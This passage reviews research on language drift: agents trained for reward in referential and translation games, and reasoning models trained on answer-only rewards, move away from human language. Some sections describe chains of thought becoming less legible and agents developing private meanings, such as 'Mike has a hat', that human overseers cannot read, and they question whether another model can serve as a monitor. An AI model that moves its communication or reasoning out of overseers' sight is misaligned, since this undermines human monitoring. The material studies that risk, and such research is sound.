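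Gupta and colleagues instead train a growing population of agents. Training starts with supervised learning on 5,000 human examples and then repeats a cycle. A "meta-listener" learns to play with every speaker stored so far. The newest speaker then learns by playing with the meta-listener, and trains on the human examples again before it is stored. A meta-speaker learns from the stored listeners in the same way. The meta-agents are trained to find weights that adapt quickly to a new partner, rather than weights that score best with any one partner. Gupta and colleagues report that their agents did better than those of earlier methods, both with familiar partners and with people. As in the earlier recipe, the human examples come first and the agents return to them after every round of play.

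### Games that last longer than one message

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues used two games, each ending after one message and one answer. They note that they did not test agents that must make a series of decisions, or agents that have already learned from large amounts of text.

Toquebiau and colleagues tested the first of these cases. Their agents had to catch prey or collect objects over many steps, and learned the task and their simple language together from the beginning. The training objective had three parts: one rewarded success in the task, one taught agents to produce the right description of an observation, and one taught them to match descriptions with observations. The researchers adjusted the weights of the parts during training so that all three improved at a similar rate.

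When the researchers mixed agents from separate training runs, teams with the shared language became only moderately less successful, and they beat teams with invented codes in every combination. Agents that had learned the language but could not send messages also did better than silent agents that had never learned it. This suggests that learning to describe a scene improved how the agents represented it.

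The study does not show how few examples would be enough, because a program wrote a correct description of any observation the agents might make. With only a few human descriptions, the agents would face the same gaps as in the ten-word game.

### The same recipe on colours and grammar

*NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on human examples before they played with each other, to study how languages change. The examples were English colour names from a game in which a person described one of three colour chips so that a partner could pick it out. The study used 15,434 successful rounds with one-word descriptions, and trained the agents on about 12,400 of them.

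Speakers that saw all three chips then chose the same word as the person in 79% of new rounds, compared with 75% for speakers that saw only the target. A perfect score was impossible because people use different names for the same chip. The agents then played the game with each other on newly generated chips, without any human words.

Zhang, Ürker and colleagues compared the agents' vocabularies with the human one. They call a word informative if it covers a narrow range of colours. They measured a word's drift as the distance between the average colour it stood for among the agents and the average colour it stood for among humans.

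| Training | Colour words used | Average informativeness | Drift from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker sees only the target, examples only | 8.5 | 3.59 | 14.7 |
| Speaker sees only the target, examples then play | 21.1 | 5.28 | 46.2 |
| Speaker sees all three chips, examples only | 12.7 | 3.23 | 20.3 |
| Speaker sees all three chips, examples then play | 34.5 | 2.60 | 47.3 |
| People | 49.0 | 2.78 | – |

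Agents that saw all three chips and imitated people before playing with each other had the vocabulary closest in size to the human one, and their words were about as informative as human words. Like people, they tended to use narrower words when the chips looked alike. The comparison of vocabulary size is rough because the human figure pools the words of many people, and because the training encouraged varied output, which may have added words to the agents' vocabulary.

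The last column shows that play more than doubled the drift, so the agents used more English words but with meanings further from the English ones. In one example, a person called a chip "green" next to chips of other colours and "sage" next to other greens. Before play, two agents called it "green" in the first case and "olive" in the second. After they had practised on sets of similar chips, both still said "green" in the first case, but in the second case one said "purple" and the other "gray". If all three chips are green, the speaker has no other use for "purple", and a listener can learn that it means one particular shade. The game rewards this as much as it rewards "sage", just as the ten-word game rewards all 720 codes equally. The agents also never returned to the human examples once play had begun, a schedule that had done badly on photographs.

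Agents can lose grammar in the same way. Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2025), in *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents*, taught agents an artificial language with an optional marker, a small word that shows a noun's role in the sentence. After imitation alone, the agents used the marker about as often as the examples did. After play, they kept it more often in sentences where either noun could be the one acting than in other sentences, as people do in similar experiments. But people used more markers once they started communicating, while the agents dropped many and relied more on word order. The share of sentences that broke the language's rules also rose, from about 10% to between 21% and 25%.

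In *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026) deliberately let the language drift. They split the examples evenly between two word orders, so that neither the examples nor the basic rules of the game favoured one. People tend to choose the order that keeps related words close together, but the agents often put short phrases before long ones, which keeps related words close only in languages where the verb comes first. The agents developed a consistent preference like the human one only when training also rewarded the speaker for sentences that the listener could understand before they ended.

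## Why does a learned human language drift when agents are rewarded for results?

The colour-naming agents learned their words from people and then changed some of the meanings while playing for reward. Researchers call this language drift, meaning that training for reward moves an agent's messages away from the human language it first learned. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) distinguish several forms in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. In structural drift the messages lose grammar, as when "is it a cat?" shrinks to "is cat?". In semantic drift a word comes to mean something else. Drift can also lead agents and human listeners to understand the same message differently, which only tests with people can measure.

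Drift is hard to measure in most games because nobody knows exactly what the right message would have been. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which the right message is known.

### English between French and German

The speaker translates a French sentence into English, and the listener translates that English into German without seeing the French. Each agent first learned its translation task from translated TED talks. Lee and colleagues then trained the two together on only the French and German captions of 30,000 photographs, and used the English captions to measure how far the speaker's messages had drifted from English.

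The listener learns by imitating the human German. The speaker learns by REINFORCE, and its reward is the log-probability that the listener assigns to the correct German sentence:

$$R = \log p_{\text{listener}}(\text{German} \mid \text{message})$$

This reward doesn't measure the quality of the English, so a message in broken English gets the same reward as one in good English if the listener can translate both into the same German.

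Lee and colleagues scored both translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The language model in the table is a small network trained to predict Wikipedia text.

| Training on the captions | English in the middle | German at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, with the task reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
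| Task reward plus image matching | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward plus language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward plus both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. About three quarters of the German gain also appeared when the speaker was frozen and its English could not change, because the listener only had to adjust to captions after learning from talks.

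BLEU also penalises harmless rewording, which could account for part of a 15-point fall, but the messages rule it out as the main explanation. One speaker repeated the word "table" six times at the end of a sentence. Lee and colleagues had already capped the length of the English, because speakers with no incentive to stop kept sending the same word. Another speaker used "punk" for a child in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child". Nothing in the training data connects the two words, but the listener had learned the new meaning and wrote the correct German word, "Kind". Agents in a referential game can use any unused symbol for any object, and prior training in English did not remove that freedom.

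Grammar deteriorated more than content. On a separate set of sentences from the talks, the drifted speaker produced the word "to" in 22% of the places where the human translation had it, against 38% for nouns. A listener can usually work out the German sentence from the nouns and verbs, so the speaker loses little reward by dropping small words like "to".

### What a language model and an image can each hold in place

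Lee and colleagues tried two additions to the speaker's reward. The first is the log-probability of the message under the language model, which is high for plausible English. The second is a score for how well the message fits the photograph that belongs to the caption, computed by a separate network trained to match photographs with captions.

They illustrate the difference with a speaker that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". Without constraints, it might say "floopy globber". With only a language-model reward, which ties messages to the form of human language, it could say "democracy is a political system", which is good English about something else. With an added reward that ties messages to what is in the picture, it might say "a pair of elephants and a large feline".

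In the experiments, the language model accounted for most of the improvement, raising the English score from 12.38 to 21.63, but speakers trained with it overused generally common words, and quotation marks in particular. Adding the image reward raised the score by another 2 points, and Lee and colleagues did not find a case like "punk" among the speakers trained with both. The improvement from the image is small relative to the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.9 over three runs), although a test on individual sentences found it significant. With language models trained on photo captions, the score reached about 25 without any image reward, so a good part of what looks like meaning in these scores is caption style.

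The image reward also requires every sentence to come with a picture showing what it is about. Captions have such pictures, but little other writing does.

Both additions kept speakers closer to English and also raised the German score, which suggests that speakers free to say anything had not found an especially good code. REINFORCE learns from one noisy number per sentence, and the added rewards probably steered it away from poor messages it would otherwise have tried.

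### Copy, train, imitate

Lu and colleagues wanted a remedy that needs neither pictures nor a language model. They drew on iterated learning, a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Because a learner hears only a limited sample, regular patterns are passed on more easily than exceptions. Their method, seeded iterated learning, starts with agents that already know English and repeats a loop.

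1. Copy the current agents, called students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the task for a while (4,000 steps in the translation game), letting them drift.
3. Have the teacher speaker translate French captions into English, and train the student speaker briefly (200 steps) to imitate those translations.
4. Freeze the student speaker and let the student listener adapt to it for 300 steps.
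5. Start again with the improved students.

The student never trains on the task reward directly. It learns from the teacher for only a short time, in the hope that it will pick up the teacher's better translations but not its new quirks.

Lu and colleagues trained the speaker with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax instead of REINFORCE, and the language still drifted. They compared their method with supervised self-play (S2P) at several values of $\alpha$, the weight on the human examples.

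| Method | English in the middle | German at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the captions | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Task training only | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| S2P, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| S2P, $\alpha$ = 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| S2P, $\alpha$ = 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

Seeded iterated learning kept the English at its starting level and produced the best German. Its margin over S2P with a well-chosen weight $\alpha$ is less than one point, though, so the trade-off that Lu and colleagues describe for S2P appears only at the extremes of $\alpha$.

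Two findings support their account of why the loop works. In most rounds, the student's English was more probable under a language model than the teacher's, so imitation did filter out some unlikely wording. In a small object game, students that copied the teacher's full range of probabilities, instead of its single best message, drifted more the longer they imitated. That is what one would expect if copying more thoroughly also passes on the teacher's quirks.

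The loop limits drift but doesn't remove its cause. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary task training, the English score dropped sharply each time while German kept improving. The loop also can't supply English that the first student lacked. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the original speaker produced "a man named after a rock man", and the speaker trained by seeded iterated learning produced "a man that the datawall of the datad".

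Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English captions. When the raters could see the French, captions from the agents trained only on the task won 12% to 25% of comparisons with the other systems. Seeded iterated learning beat S2P in 63% of the comparisons between them, but this could be chance because the 315 judgements were spread over ten pairings.

### When examples and reward pull in opposite directions

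The scores in the table come from the point in each run when German was at its best, so they don't show what happens later. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* ran the translation game for longer. Agents trained with S2P kept their English for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly lost it, and this result was reproducible. This qualifies the advice to keep returning to the human examples during self-play, since these agents never stopped training on them and still drifted.

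S2P has two losses, one for the task and one for the human examples. Each has a gradient, which gives the changes to the weights that would reduce that loss fastest. The paper measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It hovered around 0 for most of training, so the gradients were unrelated. It turned negative when the English collapsed, and from then on a step that helped the task tended to undo what the agents had learned from the examples.

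One suspected cause is that the examples come from talks and the task from captions, and talks and captions use different words. The paper does not establish this, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell whether the conflict caused the collapse or only accompanied it. A larger $\alpha$ delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but after training, its speaker assigned a much lower probability to human translations of the captions than an S2P speaker did. Although its English looked fluent, the speaker had become a worse model of what people write. This makes sense because the method uses no human text after its initial training.

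The combined method adds the human examples to the teacher's training, while the student imitates only the teacher. This keeps the teacher's English closer to people's, and the student never has to follow two gradients at once. The combined method had the highest final English score of any method and about the same German score as the others. It did not collapse, and its gradients did not come into conflict. It modelled human text better than seeded iterated learning, but not as well as S2P. Adding the human examples to the student's training instead was unstable and never did as well. All of these results come from one game with small networks.

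### Rewarding only the answer

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain lies between the question and the answer, much as the English lay between the French and the German in the translation game. The main difference is that the same network writes and reads the chain.

Developers train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares the final answer with a known correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The chain of thought is not rewarded directly. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such rewards are not enough to ensure that the chain affects the answer or that a reader can check it. Drift is a practical problem here because people read these chains to find out what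 a model is trying to do.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask whether this reward alone can cause drift. They define drift as the distance between what people would write and what the model writes:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $z$ a chain of thought and $y$ an answer. $P$ is the probability that a person would write that chain and answer, and $\pi$ is the model's probability of doing so. The distance (a Kullback-Leibler divergence) is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and infinite if the model gives zero probability to something a person might write.

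Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit under RLVR. They imagine a model that, for each question, always writes the reasoning chain people would be least likely to write and then gives the right answer. They then move the starting model towards this imaginary one in small steps. Reward never falls, so the training objective allows every step. The probability of every ordinary chain shrinks towards zero, so the distance from human language grows past any bound.

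Supervised training on written-out solutions does limit how far the language can drift. The loss rises whenever the model gives a low probability to one of the examples, so a model whose loss never exceeds its starting value must keep giving some probability to the chains in its examples. The limit depends on the starting model and on how much the examples differ from what people write in general, and it may be very large. Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that a particular supervised run can drift further than a particular reward run. The two theorems compare how much drift the objectives permit, and don't show how much usually happens in training.

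### Drift on tasks that are new to the model

Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that where the language drifts depends on the task. Reward training often just makes a model do more reliably what it could already do, which researchers call sharpening. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that RLVR mostly preserved solutions within the original model's reach, and lost more solutions than it added. In such cases the model does not need new writing habits. If it must discover new behaviour to earn the reward, Sullivan and Koller expect it to develop new language too.

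They tested three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They trained each model by RLVR and by supervised learning, five times each from different seeds (the random numbers that start a run). To estimate drift, they cut off each chain of thought at successive tenths of its length and had three other small models guess the trained model's answer from each fragment, without seeing the question. In a second test, the guesses came from models of the same type, trained by the same method from other seeds.

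The last two columns give the area between the two training methods' legibility curves at closely matched accuracy. A negative number means that chains from RLVR were harder to follow.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after RLVR | Correct after supervised training | Gap for outside readers | Gap for readers from other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
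| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it would then invent more questions, so the checker picked up the wrong answer. It mostly had to learn to stop after answering, and its chains of thought stayed as readable as those from supervised training. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and their chains of thought became harder to read.

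The drift was mild. One Llama chain computed "2 fewer jewels than Aaron" as 2 − 25 = 23, and another called the $100 price of grooming a dog "the cost of the dog". Both reached the right answer. These are small changes in what an expression refers to, like the one with "punk", and a patient reader can still follow them.

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it rests on three models and one set of problems, and Qwen is much better at arithmetic than the other two. Equally accurate models may still differ in how clearly their chains lead to an answer, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently. An experiment that changed the task but kept the model gives stronger support. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained a Qwen model on arithmetic problems translated into Korean. After 2,000 steps,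 94% of the words in its chains were Korean. When the researchers mixed in harder problems, only 14.5% were Korean and most of the rest were English, and accuracy was 47.5% instead of 43.1%.

Supervised runs of Llama and Gemma understood the chains of other seeds better than reward-trained runs did, which Sullivan and Koller take as a sign that every run drifts in its own direction. If so, a second model trained on the same data would be a poor monitor for the first. Such drift would be expected if the reward accepts many codes equally, as it did in the ten-word game, where separate runs settled on different meanings for the same words. But the evidence doesn't settle this, because outside readers also found the reward-trained chains harder, by an even larger margin, so the chains may simply be confusing to everyone. Comparing how well a model reads its own fragments and those of a model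 from another seed would show whether each run has developed its own dialect.

### Must reward and drift rise together?

Sullivan and Koller's third and strongest theorem is that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a model to earn a higher expected reward. No finite level of drift therefore gives the highest reward, and they conclude that developers must accept more drift to keep advancing.

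The proof starts with a model that earns the highest possible reward. It always gives the answer most likely to be correct, so it gives every other answer a probability of zero. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite under the definition. Blending a little of this model into the highest-reward model within some limit on drift increases the reward, so the blend must lie outside the limit.

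The theorem assumes that people have some chance, however small, of writing any possible text, which Sullivan and Koller call a mild assumption. The infinite drift comes from human mistakes that the perfect model never makes. If the people in the reference always answered correctly, a model that wrote exactly like them would have zero drift and full reward, and the theorem would fail.

In some cases, drift may have little to do with language. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and always explain their answers in clear English. A model writes the same explanations, right and wrong, but produces the right ones more often.

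| Right answers | Drift by the definition |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |
| 100% | infinite |

Any person could read every chain in this example. The measure rises because the model has stopped making mistakes that people make, and each tenfold cut in errors adds only about 0.23. In this direction, it measures how well the model covers what people write, and it barely changes if the model writes gibberish one time in a hundred. The reverse measure is how surprising the model's text would be coming from a person. For the perfect model in the example it is ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, so the model could earn full reward with a finite allowance of drift.

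Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They grant that the drift in the theorem may lie entirely in the answers, with the chains unchanged. They reply that on a problem too hard for most people, such a model would write faulty reasoning followed by correct answers, so the reasoning would no longer mean what it appears to. That is a fair point about a model whose chains stay the same, but it leaves out a model that writes sound arguments much more often than people do, in a form a person could still follow.

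The theorem also doesn't establish how much reward is lost under a given limit. Sullivan and Koller ran no experiment on this and describe the steepness of the curve as an open question whose answer probably depends on the task. The reward that training reaches can also differ from the best attainable reward, as in the translation game, where the speakers held closest to English also produced the best German.

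Experiments on reasoning in languages other than English do show that preventing drift can lower accuracy. In the same study as the Korean experiment, a Llama model trained by RLVR on Ukrainian arithmetic improved from 54% to 71%, while the Ukrainian share of its words fell from 83% to 0.3%. Making its sampling less random during training kept about 81% of the words Ukrainian, but accuracy ended 5 to 7 points lower. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also found that rewarding a model for staying in its training language lowered its accuracy. But these models drifted into English, the human language they reason in best, so the experiments measure the loss from keeping the reasoning in Ukrainian or German, not from keeping it readable. The loss could disappear when the original model was already strong in the language. The Llama model trained in Japanese gained 6.6 points and kept 96%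 of its words Japanese.

The effect of forcing a model to use one language also differs by task. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, barred a model that mixes Chinese and English from using English. It scored 5.6 points lower on one set of mathematics problems but did better on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for consistency restored it without reducing accuracy.

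Sullivan and Koller also cite evidence that unreadable text can be useful to a model. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 and similar models often mix nonsense into their reasoning, and that removing those passages hurt their answers. A later blog post, *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, repeated the DeepSeek-R1 test through a different hosting company. The share of chains that a grading model rated highly illegible fell from 20% to none, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%, which suggests that a faulty installation caused much of the gibberish. Jose largely accepted the criticism. The rerun did not test whether the model benefits from unreadable passages when it does produce them.

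## Do agents trained on each other learn to talk to people?

The agents in the translation game drifted away from English, but no person had to act on what they wrote. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), speakers described one of two pictures, and either another agent or a person had to work out which one. The speakers that did best with their own agent partners were not the ones that did best with people.

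### What to say and how to say it

Lazaridou and colleagues divide language use into knowing how to say something and knowing what to say. An agent can learn the first skill, producing fluent English that fits a picture, from ordinary captions. It can learn the second, choosing the remark that will help a partner, from the reward in a game. The division is useful because captions are plentiful, while recordings of people playing any particular game are rare.

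The pictures came from Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 computer-made scenes with about six captions each. They show two characters, Mike and Jenny, and the captions for one scene often describe different things. One person might write that Jenny is scared of the bear and another that she and Mike are sitting by a fire. The scenes are used in a referential game in which the speaker and the listener see the same two scenes. The game has an easy set and a difficult set of 1,000 pairs each, and the two scenes in a pair look more alike in the difficult set.

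The first test measured how well good English alone would work on the difficult pairs. Given a randomly chosen human caption of the target, a human listener picked the right scene 81% of the time. When a person who could see both scenes chose the most helpful caption, the listener was right 97% of the time. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but the difference suggests that choosing what to say helps the listener considerably.

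The speakers faced three kinds of listener:

- The **joint listener** learns together with the speaker, as in most emergent communication experiments.
- The **fixed listener** learns beforehand from human captions that distinguish the target from the other scene, and then stays unchanged.
- **Human listeners** gave 400 judgements for each speaker.

The table gives success on the difficult pairs for speakers trained with a joint listener. Guessing would score 50%.

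| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code, no English | 98% | – | 50% |
| Captioner that never plays | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captioner trained further by reward | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from its original English | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Captioning and playing at the same time | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Frozen captioner with a product-of-experts reranker | 92% | 81% | 81% |
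| Frozen captioner with a noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| Human caption that shares the fewest words with the other scene's captions | 73% | 82% | 87% |

The invented code outperformed the other approaches with its own partner but was useless to people. More surprisingly, playing the game made a captioner worse with people whenever the reward changed its own weights. These captioners scored 62% to 71% with people, compared with 78% for the captioner that never played.

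With 400 judgements, each figure from the human evaluation could be off by about four points in either direction. The noisy-channel reranker's eight-point lead over plain captioning is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the product-of-experts reranker's three-point lead could be.

### Choosing among twenty captions

A reranker is a small network that chooses among sentences that another model has written. The noisy-channel version works as follows.

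1. The captioner learns from human captions, and the researchers then freeze its weights.
2. For each game, the captioner looks at the target alone and produces 20 candidate captions.
3. The captioner's own probabilities, rescaled so that the 20 add up to 1, show how natural each caption is for the target.
4. The reranker compares the words of each caption, ignoring their order, with both scenes, and estimates how likely a listener is to pick the target on reading them.
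5. The speaker multiplies the two numbers for each caption and chooses by the result.
6. The listener's choice earns the speaker 1 or −1, and REINFORCE adjusts only the reranker.

In symbols, the probability of choosing caption $s$ is

$$\pi(s\mid u,t)\propto p(t\mid s,u)\;p(s\mid u_t)$$

where $u$ stands for both scenes, $t$ for the position of the target and $u_t$ for the target scene itself. In an invented example with three candidates instead of 20, Jenny sits on the ground in both scenes but wears a hat only in the target.

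| Caption | Natural for the target | Listener would pick the target | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jenny is sitting on the ground" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40% |
| "Jenny is wearing a hat" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 58% |
| "Mike is holding a ball" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2% |

The captioner alone would score the first caption higher, but that caption is true of both scenes, so the reranker picks the one that distinguishes them. Since the captioner is frozen, the game can change which sentence the speaker picks but not how the captioner forms sentences.

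The product-of-experts reranker merges the two scenes into one list of numbers and scores each caption against that list, so it doesn't explicitly estimate what a listener would do. It did better than the noisy-channel reranker with its own partner (92% against 83%) but worse with people, and the experiments don't show why.

Both rerankers depend on at least one of the captioner's 20 sentences being useful. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to do poorly with a general language model, because few of its samples would fit the situation.

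### Measuring the three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues measure structural drift by a message's log-probability under a language model that is not given the pictures, and semantic drift by its log-probability under a model that is given the target. Lower log-probabilities mean more drift. The researchers also count how many of the message's words and three-word sequences appear in human captions of the same scene.

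| Speaker | Structural score | Semantic score | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner that never plays | −8.6 | −7.7 | 78% |
| Captioner trained further by reward | −442.0 | −279.6 | 62% |
| Captioning and playing at the same time | −18.1 | −19.7 | 71% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | −10.0 | −8.6 | 86% |

The measures identify the worst messages, such as one from the captioner trained by reward that began "it is camping" and then kept repeating the last word. Ungrammatical text is improbable under either model, though, so a poor semantic score may only reflect bad grammar. The measures also don't rank the good speakers correctly. The noisy-channel reranker scored slightly worse than the plain captioner on both measures but did much better with people, because neither measure takes the other scene into account.

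The meaning of captions can drift even when the captioner is frozen. The product-of-experts reranker sometimes chose captions that used "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree". The captioner writes some wrong captions, and the reranker can be rewarded for choosing them if its partner has learned what they signal.

Lazaridou and colleagues use "pragmatic drift" to mean that a person interprets a message differently from how the speaker expects. They roughly measure it as the joint listener's success minus people's success. A positive gap suggests that the joint listener is picking up something from the message that people are not.

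### "Mike has a hat"

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift can occur without the other two kinds by having the speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target. Every message was therefore fluent and true, and training on the game could change only which caption the speaker sent.

In one test game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the agent's partner picked the right one.

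Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target's pixels had a certain brightness. Suppose it was brightness. Early in training, the speaker happens to send the hat caption in a few games where the target is the darker scene, and the listener happens to pick that scene. Both are rewarded, so the speaker sends the caption more often when the target is darker, and the listener becomes more likely to pick the darker scene when it receives the caption. Eventually the caption means "the darker one" to both agents, much as a symbol could mean "the higher one" for Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents. The sentence would still score well on the drift measures, because a person wrote it about that scene.

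The gap grew as the game trained more of the agents. The joint listener learned to read messages in every case, and the table lists what else learned in each.

| Also trained in the game | Joint listener | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% | +8 |

Once the image networks can change, the agents can learn to notice the same details in a scene, including details that people ignore. The gap widened by twelve points. Eight of those came from the agents doing better and four from people doing worse, and a four-point drop is close to what chance could produce. The agents seem to have added private meanings to the English more than they replaced it. Even so, the added meanings are a problem for anyone who reads such messages to learn what two agents are telling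 each other.

### Training against a listener that does not change

A fixed listener doesn't learn, so it can't help build a private code. Before speakers were trained against it, its choices also significantly predicted human success, so it was a fair stand-in for people. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore retrained four speakers with rewards from the fixed listener.

| Speaker | People, after joint training | People, after fixed training | Fixed listener, after fixed training |
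|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner trained by reward, with penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Captioning and playing at the same time | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 86% | 87% | 88% |

Two speakers improved by five or six points with people, and the others barely changed. The fixed listener also became a worse predictor of human success. For the second and third speakers, its success matched people's exactly after joint training, but exceeded people's by 12 and 7 points after the speakers trained against it. A speaker can learn quirks of an unchanging listener that people don't share.

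Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a much larger speaker, Molmo, against simulated listeners. Molmo is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and its task was to describe an object in a photograph so that a listener could click on it. Before this training, its descriptions averaged 15.4 words and led people to the right object 75.2% of the time. Descriptions written by people averaged 3.4 words and succeeded 92.5% of the time.

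Rewarding the speaker whenever another copy of Molmo pointed at the right object raised its success with people to 86.0%, though its descriptions grew to 18.1 words. This training changed the speaker's weights, an approach that had harmed the captioners of 2020. One likely reason it worked better here is that both copies had already learned from far more human language. Wright and Suhr also penalized the speaker for departing from the original model, but a similar penalty had not been enough to prevent the harm to the smaller captioner.

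They also trained a listener on eye-tracking recordings to predict where people look as they hear each word. A speaker rewarded for every word that moved the predicted gaze closer to the object used only 4.0 words and was about as successful with people as the original model (75.5%).

A simulated listener can mislead researchers about how well a speaker communicates with people. One of Wright and Suhr's speakers earned reward only for the words up to the listener's first correct guess, and its descriptions shrank to two words. Their score combines success and brevity to measure the distance from human-written descriptions, so lower is better. The original model scored 1.41. This speaker scored 0.99 with a different machine listener but 1.49 with people, whose success rate fell to 66.8%.

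### Conceptual pacts between people

Lazaridou and colleagues compare the private reading of "Mike has a hat" to a conceptual pact, psychologists' term for a temporary agreement between two people to think of an object in a particular way. The two people mark the agreement by using the same words for the object.

Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, describes how she and Herbert Clark found evidence of such pacts. Two people who could not see each other talked until they had put identical sets of picture cards in the same order. At first the cards included only one fish, one dog, one car and one shoe, so "fish" was enough. Then the researchers added other fish, dogs, cars and shoes, and speakers had to be more specific, for example by saying "the rainbow fish". Finally, the researchers brought back the original set.

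Speakers kept the exact longer term in 46% to 52% of cases, although "fish" would have been clear and shorter. They did so more often if they had used the longer term for several rounds, and they were more likely to go back to "fish" with a new partner. Different pairs chose the same term for the same object only 10% of the time, so the terms depended heavily on who was talking.

The agents' shared reading of "Mike has a hat" also depended on their history together, but people agree on their terms openly. One speaker in Brennan's experiments offered "it's a fish with different colors", the partner answered "yeah", and both used "fish" from then on. People's words also keep their ordinary meaning, so a stranger can usually see why someone would call that fish a rainbow fish. A stranger could not work out from "Mike has a hat" that the target is the darker scene.

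Repeating a term does not prove a pact exists. *When conceptual pacts are broken* contrasts pacts with a simpler explanation, that people merely remember which expression went with an object.

### Do language models form pacts?

In three experiments from 2026, versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly described the same unfamiliar objects. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used ten tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. Partners alternated as describer over 50 turns and saw the right answer after each one. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 12 baskets with no obvious names. The same partner described the baskets in all four rounds while the other matched them, and both could chat freely.

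| Pair | Tangrams, first to last block | Baskets, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 80% to over 90% |
| Person and model | 54% to about 70% | Model describes: 85%, then falling by about 15 points a round. Person describes: lowest of all at the start, no improvement |
| Two models | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% |

People shortened their descriptions, as Brennan's pairs had done. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Mixed pairs did badly in both experiments.

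The experiments gave conflicting results for pairs of models, possibly because their settings differed. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, and in later rounds it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which lowers accuracy whether or not the partners understand each other's words. With some reasoning allowed, pairs of models scored between 92% and 100% in the last round, but Zeng and colleagues ran each of those settings only once or twice. Their conclusion that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint" of an ability to build common ground is stronger than this evidence allows. There is better evidence that pairs of models are verbose, since they began with about three times as many words as pairs of people and did not become briefer.

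Jones and colleagues tested whether style was the obstacle. GPT-5 mostly described tangrams by their geometry, while people preferred comparisons such as "the ice skater". The researchers told the model to use comparisons, be brief and shorten its descriptions over time. With this prompt, its messages became as short as people's and pairs of models still did very well, but pairs of a person and a model remained less accurate than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a shared way of seeing the figures, which two copies of one model have from the start.

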